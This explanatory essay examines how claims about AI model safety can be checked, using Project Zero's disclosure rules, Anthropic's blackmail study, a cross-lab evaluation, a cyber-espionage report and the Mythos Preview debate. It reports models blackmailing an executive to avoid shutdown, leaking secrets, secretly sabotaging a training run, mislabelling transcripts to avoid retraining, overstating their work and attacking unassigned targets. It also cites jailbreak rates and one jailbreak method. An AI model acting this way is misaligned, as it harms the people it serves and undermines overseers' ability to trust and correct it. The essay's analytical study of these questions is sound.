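Software companies have dealt with accusations from competitors for years. Project Zero, a team at Google, looks for security flaws in widely used software, including software made by Google's rivals. When it finds a flaw, it sends the vendor a detailed technical description and releases proof-of-concept code that demonstrates the flaw. The vendor has 90 days to release a fix. If it does, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix; otherwise, it publishes them at the deadline (Project Zero, 2019). The deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

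From 2019 to 2021, the team reported 376 flaws under the 90-day deadline, of which 96 went to Microsoft, 85 to Apple and 60 to Google itself. Schoen (2022) gives figures for the flaws that vendors had fixed by early 2022:

| Vendor | Flaws fixed | Fixed within 90 days | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 73 | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 61 | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 53 | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 24 | 25 |
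| All vendors | 346 | 294 | 61 |

By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had counted a total of 2,131 flaws, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them before the deadline. The figure is 96.9% for the period since February 2015, when the team began allowing short extensions.

These rates are some evidence that the reports are accurate, as well as a measure of how fast vendors act, because a vendor has no reason to fix a flaw that does not exist. Vendors declined to fix only 14 of the 376 flaws, and some of those may have been real but minor. Schoen acknowledges that vendors may act faster on Project Zero's reports than on other people's, partly because they know the team will publish. But the threat of publication would put little pressure on a vendor if the report were wrong.

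Google says that Project Zero follows the same procedure for Google's own products, reporting flaws in Chrome and Android as an outside researcher would, and that Google's other teams normally get no early access to its reports on competitors' software. The team's issue tracker is public, so Microsoft or Apple can look for exceptions. Google lists ten extensions beyond its normal rules, out of 2,103 cases. The longest, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that affected most of the industry.

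The team's choice of targets can still give a false impression. Between 2019 and 2021 it counted 76 fixed flaws in Apple's iPhone software and six in Google's Pixel phones. The iPhone count is higher partly because it includes apps such as iMessage and Safari, whose fixes Apple ships as part of its operating system, while the team left out the many Android apps whose fixes Google distributes separately. All 76 reports could therefore be correct even if the iPhone is not the less secure phone.

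Microsoft objected to the policy in January 2015, after Google published a flaw in a Microsoft product two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. Microsoft had asked Google to wait for Microsoft's regular monthly update on 13 January. Microsoft's *A call for better coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2015) said the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) replied that Microsoft had forced its own self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier. Microsoft and Google both had commercial reasons for the policies they preferred. But nobody disputed that the flaw was real, since Microsoft had already prepared a fix. The dispute was over whether Google should have waited two more days.

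Google enforced its deadline rigidly so that it could not choose when to publish. A competitor with that choice might hold back a damaging report until the week of a rival's product launch. The following month, Project Zero introduced a 14-day grace period for vendors that commit to releasing a fix within that time. The grace period would have covered Microsoft's case. According to Google (2015), it also extended the 90-day deadline to the rest of the company.

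The policy has changed several times since. Under the 2020 version, the team waited the full 90 days by default, even if the vendor fixed the flaw in 20 (Willis, 2020). In 2021 it adopted the present rule, which gives users 30 days to install a fix before the details come out. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it makes a public announcement within about a week of reporting a flaw. The announcement names the vendor, the product and the deadline but contains no technical details (Willis, 2025). An AI company could do the same for a finding that is too dangerous to publish immediately. Rivals could not check the warning at first, but they would know when to expect the evidence.

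The comparison with AI has limits, because a software flaw usually has an identifiable cause that engineers can correct, whereas a model might misbehave in 3% of conversations for reasons nobody understands. Fixing the model might require months of retraining, so a 90-day deadline could pass without a fix. A reproducible demonstration would still settle whether the misbehaviour happens.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

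Anthropic came fairly close to Project Zero's standard in June 2025 with *Agentic misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers, including its own. Each model played an AI agent that could read and send a fictional company's emails. The agent learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. In the main version, the researchers also gave the model the goal of serving American interests, which conflicted with the company's new strategy. They counted how often the model tried to blackmail the executive.

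In a separate scenario, a supposed competitor asked the agent for confidential military blueprints. The table gives results for six of the models, each from 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail, with a conflicting goal and a threat of replacement | Blackmail, with the threat only | Leaked blueprints, with the conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% | 73% | 100% |
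| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama, once in 100 runs. This control shows that the models were reacting to the threat or the conflict, not simply misusing any secret they came across.

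Anthropic's own model tied for the highest blackmail rate, but the way the researchers developed the scenarios is even better evidence that the study was not an attack on competitors. They repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, and only then tried them on other companies' models. Rivals therefore could not complain that Anthropic had searched for weaknesses particular to their models. Claude's rate is probably higher than it would have been if the researchers had developed the prompts on GPT-4.1.

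Anthropic released the code, so OpenAI or Google could run the scenarios on their own models and read what the models wrote. They could also change the prompts to see whether the results held. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero without the conflicting goal, so a company that wanted to embarrass OpenAI could have published only the 80% figure.

Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, a summary on the education company DeepLearning.AI's website, stresses that carefully designed prompts had left the models few options. Anthropic largely concedes this. The emails implied that the executive would not listen to reason and that nobody who could overrule him was available, which left blackmail as the only way to avoid replacement. They also placed the affair and the shutdown close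 together, and the models may have treated the affair as a clue they were meant to use. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use.

The models may also have recognised that they were in a test. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the scenario was real, it classified the situation as real in 21% of 500 runs. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of those runs, compared with 6.5% of the runs it classified as a test. This suggests that the model did not blackmail the executive merely because it recognised the scenario as fictional, but Anthropic warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

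Other researchers could investigate the objection because they had the scenario. Francesca Gomez, in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025), ran the blackmail scenario on ten models and reproduced the behaviour at an average rate of about 39%. When she gave the models a reporting channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to about 1%. Her result supports both sides, because an outsider could reproduce the blackmail, but it depended heavily on the models having no better option.

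A published test also becomes less useful with age. In their 2026 follow-up, Lynch and colleagues mention that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Rivals can check this by running the old code on newer Claude models, but they could not tell from a low blackmail rate whether the models had become more trustworthy in general or had only learned to behave in similar scenarios.

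The follow-up also shows how much the results depend on which models researchers use to develop a scenario. In one new scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an AI training experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the other eleven models never did so, and Kimi K2.6 did it once. But the researchers developed this scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn readers not to treat the rates as a ranking. Google has good reason to investigate its model's behaviour, but the rates don't justify its customers in concluding that Claude is safer.

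### Two labs test each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of the external filters on its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's side. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, behaved as well as Claude or better overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved worse, and in simulated conversations they often helped users with clearly harmful requests, including for advice on planning terrorist attacks. All the models except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and sometimes came to encourage users who seemed delusional.

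OpenAI (2025) also reported mixed findings on Claude. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and one successful method was to rephrase a forbidden request as a question about the past. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but gave more false answers.

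The favourable findings are the easiest to believe, because each company was praising a competitor. The criticisms also had some protection against error, because the companies exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. But reporting on each other's models on the same day might have made both reports milder, since each company expected criticism from the other and so had a reason to be polite.

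The technical problems were more serious. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude and used a tool-use format unfamiliar to OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic also could not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage. Claude succeeded more often than OpenAI's models on a test of covert sabotage, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to these limitations. A test can therefore unintentionally favour the company that built it.

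OpenAI found an error in the other direction, which made a competitor's model look worse. On one jailbreak test, its automatic grader scored Claude slightly lower than OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini. Researchers read a large selection of the failures and concluded that the grader had caused most of the gap, often by marking a tactful refusal as a failure. If OpenAI had published only the scores, it would have misled readers about Claude even though it had reported the scores accurately.

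Neither company claimed to have made a precise comparison. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much coordination. They thought publishing the tests would often be more practical. Publishing them would also let a company check a rival's warning without the rival's help.

### An espionage report without indicators

Anthropic gave outsiders much less to check when it announced in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a hacking campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company detected the activity in mid-September. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports Anthropic's claim that the group tried to infiltrate about 30 targets and used AI for 80–90% of the work.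 The targets included technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers got into a handful of them.

Such reports from security companies usually include indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses the attackers used or the digital fingerprints of their files. Defenders can search their own records for these. One security consultant complained that Anthropic had given no indicators and no hint of how it had identified the attackers, and called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

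US senator Chris Murphy responded to Anthropic's announcement by calling for stricter regulation of AI. In reply, Yann LeCun of Meta accused Anthropic of using the report against open models. He told Murphy that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture" and called their studies dubious, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*.

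LeCun's theory is weaker than it may seem, because the hackers used Claude, a closed model, and got past Anthropic's safeguards. That would be an odd story for a company to invent to discredit open models. The story did help Anthropic commercially in one way, by showing that the company could detect and stop the campaign because it had never released Claude's weights.

The consultant's complaint is stronger because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and the authorities, so they may have received technical details that the public did not. It also acknowledged in its full report that Claude often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes invented results, so the human operators had to check its work. This weakened the most dramatic reading of events. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's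 speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. These clarifications were useful, but they did not let an outsider confirm who the hackers were or how much of the work Claude had done.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a recipient could hardly doubt the general claim that AI models can carry out much of an intrusion themselves. But the attack is not evidence that a Chinese group used Claude this way in 2025, or that the 80–90% figure was right.

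### What a checkable warning contains

The missing details in these cases suggest what a company should publish. The table uses the example of a lab that thinks a shared training method makes models conceal their mistakes. The numbers are invented.

| Item | What the lab might publish |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version of the model and the date of the test |
| Test conditions | The full instructions, the available tools, and which safeguards were switched off |
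| Number of runs | 100 |
| Failure rate | 30 of 100, with a 95% confidence interval of 22–40% |
| Comparison | 2 of 100 for a similar model trained without the method |
| Raw transcripts | All 200, including those in which the model behaved well |
| Refuting result | The claim is wrong if other labs find no such difference between models trained with and without the method |

The number of runs matters most when a model seems safe. If it never fails in 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. After 100 runs without a failure, the upper limit is about 4%. A company that ran a test 20 times on each model could therefore easily miss a fault in its own model that it had found in a rival's.

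Comparing the model with others shows whether the problem is limited to one company. To test a claim about a training method, the lab also needs a model that differs only in its training. Without that comparison, a high failure rate shows that the model conceals mistakes but gives little evidence of why.

Transcripts let the recipient check the grading, which another AI model often does. Claude models graded the conversations in Anthropic's half of the 2025 exercise. In 2026, Lynch and colleagues asked several models to label transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instructions on ethical grounds. When the prompt said a truthful label would be used to train this behaviour away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When the prompt didn't say this, the rate was 28%. The researchers had chosen examples that Claude was likely to care about, so these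 rates would not apply to ordinary grading. But a recipient should be able to regrade the transcripts with a different model, or read some of them.

Companies are most likely to leave out the item stating what result would refute their warning. If rivals then find nothing, the company can always reply that they looked in the wrong place. That reply might be correct, but the company should have said beforehand where to look.

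A company whose finding would be dangerous to publish in full can still provide most of this information. It can publish the model version, the number of runs and the failure rate, describe the harmful task only in general terms, and give the prompts and transcripts to the affected labs. Another frontier lab would normally have the staff and computing power to repeat the test. A university might not, and Brundage and colleagues pointed out that who can assess a developer's claims depends partly on who has such resources.

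### When a doubted warning justifies a test

Checking also takes time and effort, so the recipient has to decide whether it is worthwhile. In the first section's example, a competitor's warning raised the probability of danger to 18%, which was too low to justify a pause. Pausing would cause a loss of 15, and the danger, if real, would cause an avoidable loss of 50. Suppose the lab can also run a test that causes a loss of 1, including staff time and any harm that occurs during the test.

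If the lab ignores the warning, its expected loss is 18% of 50, or about 9. If it pauses immediately, it loses 15. If it runs a perfectly reliable test, it loses 1 on the test and pauses only if the danger is real, which adds an expected loss of 15 × 18%, or 2.7, for a total of about 3.7.

A less reliable test can miss a real danger, in which case the lab suffers the loss of 50, or flag a safe method, in which case the lab pauses unnecessarily.

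| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore the warning | 9.1 |
| Pause immediately | 15.0 |
| Test that makes no mistakes | 3.7 |
| Test that detects 80% of dangers and flags 5% of safe methods | 5.6 |
| Test that detects 60% of dangers and flags 30% of safe methods | 10.0 |

The middling test is much better than ignoring the warning. The poor test is worse than ignoring it, and would save the lab almost nothing even if it were free. A positive result would raise the probability of danger to only 31%, barely above the 30% that justifies a pause. If the test were any less informative, the lab would do the same thing whatever the result, and would have no reason to run it.

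If a perfect test cost 1, it would be worth running at any probability of danger above about 3%, so this lab should have tested the method before it heard from the competitor. But a lab uses hundreds of methods, any of which might have a hidden flaw, and it can't test them all for everything. Even a warning from a source it distrusts helps it decide what to test. The warning also justifies more expensive tests. If a perfect test cost 4, the lab would not buy it at the original 10% probability, because ignoring the danger would cost 5 on average and testing would cost 5.5. At the 18% probability after the warning, ignoring the danger would cost 9.1 and testing would cost 6.7.

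The recipient should repeat the warner's test exactly before designing its own. If it can't reproduce the result, the warner may have made a mistake or left something out. If it can, a second test with different scenarios and a different grader can show whether the result depended on a quirk of the first, since rerunning the warner's code also repeats any errors in it.

A lab that checks a warning about its own product also has a stake in the result. In 2026, when Anthropic re-ran the test behind Amazon's warning about Fable 5, it had an obvious reason to hope for a reassuring result. Such a lab can make its answer more believable by deciding before the test what failure rate would make it pause, and publishing the transcripts afterwards.

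## Who can confirm a warning, and how independent are they?

A lab often can't test a rival's claim because only the rival can use the model in question. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release, competitors couldn't run it to check. The recipient of such a warning has to rely on someone with access, ideally a *third-party evaluator*, a body that tests a model and is neither its developer nor a competitor of the developer.

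### Four questions about a confirmer

In the first section's example, a competitor's warning raised the probability of danger to 18%, and a disinterested tester's confirmation raised it to 78%. That calculation assumed that the tester ran its own test and would have published either result. With a real confirmer, the recipient should ask:

- Who pays it?
- Who gives it access to the model?
- Who can stop it from publishing?
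- Did it run its own test, or review the warner's?

Suppose the warner invites five testers, each as accurate as the one in the example, and can block any report. If there is no danger, each tester has a 5% chance of wrongly confirming the warning, so there is a 23% chance that at least one does. The warner can then publish only the confirming reports. A confirmer that only reads the warner's own results will miss any mistake that doesn't show in them, and might endorse 40% of false warnings. The table uses these invented rates and assumes that the confirmers' errors are otherwise independent of the warner's.

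| Confirmation | Chance of it if the danger is real | Chance of it if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after warning and confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tester runs its own test and publishes any result | 80% | 5% | 16 | 78% |
| The warner can block any of five testers | Almost 100% | 23% | 4.4 | 50% |
| A reviewer reads the warner's results | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 33% |

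A recipient who sees only the published report can't tell the first case from the second. The recipient also needs to know how many testers the warner approached and what happened to the other reports.

An evaluator that depends on a lab for income, or for access to its next model, has a reason to please the lab. If the lab is warning that a model is dangerous, pleasing it means agreeing. People usually worry about the opposite bias, that such an evaluator will call a dangerous model safe.

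### Who does the confirming

The main candidates differ on all four questions.

| Confirmer | Who pays | Who gives access | Who can block a report | Whose test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | British taxpayers | The lab, voluntarily | The British government | Its own |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | American taxpayers | The lab, or nobody if the weights are public | The Commerce Department | Its own |
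| METR | Donors | The lab | Sometimes the lab | Its own, plus reviews of the lab's |
| Security firms | Their customers | The lab, or nobody if the weights are public | The firm, unless it has signed an agreement with the lab | Their own |
| Customers of the warner | Themselves, sometimes with free credits from the warner | The warner | The customer, within its contract | Their own use of the model |

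AISI depends on labs for cooperation, though not for money. The British government also wants AI companies to invest in the country, and signed an agreement with Anthropic in February 2025 on using AI in public services. In May 2026 AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing and safeguards. These ties haven't prevented AISI from publishing awkward results. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that AISI had tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's filters for cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment.

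CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American industry. CAISI has tested American and Chinese models, and in 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's Fable 5.

METR has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access and computing credits. Its freedom to publish depends on its agreement with each company. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, whereas under a 2026 agreement Anthropic can redact METR's findings but not veto them. A recipient should therefore check the terms for each report before judging how independent METR was.

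Security firms know the subject well, but a frightening or reassuring result would help most of them sell their products. Customers are the least independent, because the company issuing the warning chooses them, but they can still be good witnesses about their own systems. For example, a company that maintains a web browser can tell whether a reported flaw in it is real, whoever reported it.

### The Mythos warning

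Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned on 7 April that the company's Mythos Preview model could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other AI developers to have similar models before long, and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible first.

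It therefore gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

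Altman attacked the announcement later that month on the podcast *Core Memory*. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, which relays a Business Insider report, he compared Anthropic to someone who announces that they have built a bomb and are about to drop it on you, and then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. He thought "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group. But he also said that some safety concerns were legitimate and that very dangerous models would need a different kind of release.

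The joke gets the direction of the money wrong, because Anthropic was, at least at first, giving its partners the $100 million in credits. Altman also had an obvious interest. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI was finalising a similar model that it would also release only to a small set of companies, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Nolan's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had introduced its own cybersecurity model by 16 April. Altman had also issued far more frightening warnings himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

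Others without a competing model were suspicious too. In *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a Straits Times columnist called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Limiting access might also suit a company that lacked the computing power to offer an expensive model to everyone. Withholding the model cost Anthropic sales, which makes it a costly signal of a sort, but the publicity may have made up for much of the loss.

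None of this shows what the model could do. People on both sides also treated three separate claims as one: that Mythos Preview was highly capable, that no other model could do the same things, and that withholding it was the right response.

### How capable the model was

AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and ran its own tests. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that AISI had been running the same kinds of test on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on equal terms.

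The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other test uses a cyber range, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

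Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It didn't complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the ranges had no human defenders and few of the defensive tools that a well-run company uses, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

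In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to compare the models precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 11% to 60% for a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, and 31% to 83% for one that succeeds in 6. If the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, a gap at least this wide would still appear about a quarter of the time. The results show that both models could do something no model had done before April, but they don't show which was better.

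Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, read AISI's April results as independent support for Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities. The results support that claim only partly, because AISI's tests were built to contain weaknesses, whereas Anthropic's most striking claim was that the model had found flaws in real software that experts had studied for decades.

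The people who maintain the affected software are better placed to judge whether a reported flaw is real. Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. It also described a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers of both programs fixed the flaws, which is good evidence that the flaws were real.

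Anthropic couldn't safely describe flaws that nobody had fixed, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one published earlier. The hash prevents Anthropic from inventing the findings afterwards, but it doesn't show that a flaw is serious or even that it exists.

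Results from other software varied. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their systems), collects several of them. The Firefox team fixed 423 security flaws in April, 271 of them found by Mythos Preview. Palo Alto Networks, one of Anthropic's launch partners, also reported finding many more flaws, but didn't separate Mythos Preview's contribution from those of other models.

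The most prominent sceptic among maintainers was Daniel Stenberg, who runs curl, a widely used program for transferring data. He called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". When someone scanned his code with Mythos Preview, he expected a long list of problems, but the scan found only one real vulnerability, of low severity. Other AI tools had earlier found a dozen or more, though he accepted that those may have been easier to find.

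Stenberg had nothing to sell and knew the code better than anyone, so he is a good witness about curl. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and much smaller than a browser. The essay argues that finding one flaw there may reflect the state of curl's code more than the model's ability. The Firefox figure may also overstate Mythos Preview's advantage over other new models, since a team using a different one just as intensively might have found many of the same flaws.

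There is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was highly capable, from a government institute that ran its own tests and from maintainers who checked the flaws in their own code. Even AISLE, a security company that disputed much of the announcement, accepted that results of this kind were real.

### Whether other models could match it

AISLE sells a system that uses AI to find and fix software flaws, and it can run on models from several developers. If Mythos Preview were the only model that could do this work, AISLE would have a commercial problem. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort reports that the company tried to reproduce two of Anthropic's findings with small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download.

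He gave eight models the function in the FreeBSD operating system that contained one of the flaws, with some explanation of what the code did. All eight found the flaw, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder to find. One model recovered the full reasoning and another got most of it, while a third labeled the code secure.

The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* presented such results as a serious blow to Anthropic's claims, but Fort says plainly that his experiment didn't demonstrate that small models could find and exploit the flaws by themselves. He had shown each model where to look, and AISLE's prompt for the OpenBSD flaw also included a hint about the cause. Mythos Preview, by contrast, was given the whole program and asked to find a vulnerability.

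A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after FreeBSD had fixed it. Fort tested six models three times each on both the faulty and the fixed code. Every model flagged the faulty code every time, but only one labelled the fixed code safe every time. Three flagged the fixed code in all three runs, so their alarms had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Fort added these results to his article and argued that they showed why a good system around the model matters.

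Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, gave models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. According to the penetration tester's essay, none identified either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed to the right function. The contrast with AISLE's eight out of eight suggests that the wording of the prompt and the context made a large difference.

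AISLE replied with a scanner that searches code without anyone telling it where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw using models as small as the cheapest in the earlier test. AISLE published the scanner, so others could check its results. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran it on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both at first appeared to miss the flaw, but a second run made that result less clear. AISLE has also found new flaws. It counts three recent FreeBSD security advisories credited to itself and three to an Anthropic researcher using Claude.

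The four questions also apply to people who doubt a warning. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, called the Mythos announcement marketing hype and cited AISLE's research as his main evidence. The penetration tester later found that Schneier apparently advises AISLE. A recipient therefore shouldn't count Schneier and AISLE as two independent sources, though the connection doesn't make AISLE's experiment wrong.

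An attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in May that Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it. This emphasis was convenient for Anthropic by then, because critics had concentrated on finding flaws. But Anthropic's April announcement had already mentioned exploits, and Fort accepted that building them was where a model like Mythos Preview really stood apart.

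An outside benchmark, ExploitBench, supports them. It measures how far a model can turn known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Mythos Preview gained full control with 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 with one or two. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, also found Mythos Preview substantially better than earlier models at spotting possible flaws in source code, but thought GPT-5.5 was still probably the better choice for most work because it cost much less.

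Gary Marcus argued that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend in AI progress. He may well have been right about general ability, but AISI's data suggest otherwise for cyberattacks. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, and in May it reported that Mythos Preview had substantially exceeded this trend. GPT-5.5 had also done so, which supports Anthropic over Marcus but weakens any claim that Mythos Preview was unique. AISI also warned that its estimate relied on only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

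Being on trend wouldn't make a model safe. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows to almost six times as long in a year, and a model exactly on trend could be the first that can take over a company's network.

Mythos Preview was therefore ahead of public models at building exploits, but not clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 at attacking simulated networks. With help, cheap models could also find at least some of the same flaws. Anthropic itself had predicted that its lead would be short. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* explains that the model's skill came from general improvements in AI, not from special training in hacking, so other labs making similar improvements could expect similar results.

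### Whether withholding it was right

Withholding the model gave defenders a head start. If Anthropic had released it to everyone on 7 April, attackers could have searched Firefox for the same 271 flaws while the Firefox team was still fixing them. How much this helped depends on how soon attackers could get a model as good. The head start may have been substantial against attackers building exploits, but it was short against attacks on weakly defended networks, because GPT-5.5 was publicly available within weeks.

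Restricting access also meant that a hospital or small software company outside the chosen group had to defend itself with weaker tools. Fort worried that Anthropic was concentrating an important means of defence in one company's hands, and that organisations might wait for Mythos Preview when they could already use cheaper models. The choice of partners also suited Anthropic. The launch partners included Amazon and Google, which were large investors in the company, and Microsoft and Nvidia, which had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $15 billion in it between them. A neutral body might have picked the same four, since they run or supply much of the world's computing.

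Other labs have acted as if restriction was sensible. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) notes a *Time* article on leading companies limiting access to their strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind for biological research. A competitor that gives up sales by limiting access provides better evidence than one that only comments on a podcast. But restricted models attract attention and important customers, so OpenAI might have copied Anthropic because the approach worked commercially.

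Nobody has measured how many attacks the delay prevented or how many defenders it left exposed. AISI's tests don't address either question, so someone could accept all the results and still think Anthropic should have released the model sooner, or to many more organisations. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a wider programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

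### Amodei's warning about DeepSeek

Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview concerned its own model, but in February 2025 Amodei had warned about a competitor's. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones and alarmed investors in American AI. In January 2025 Amodei published an essay arguing that the United States should tighten its controls on exporting advanced chips to China. The following month he told the podcast *ChinaTalk* that DeepSeek's model was "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" in Anthropic's test for biological-weapons information, and that it had no blocks at all against producing the information.

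Amodei described the test only in outline. It checked whether a model would produce dangerous information that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic didn't publish the questions or the scores. It had good reason to keep the questions secret, but it could have published how many there were and how often each model refused. Amodei also made a fair qualification for someone with an interest in raising alarm: he said he didn't think DeepSeek's models were "literally dangerous" yet, though they might become so.

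Researchers at Cisco, working with the University of Pennsylvania, had already published a test that anyone could check. On 31 January 2025 they reported the results of an automated attack on R1 using 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They compared R1 with five American models.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 96% |
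| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 36% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 26% |

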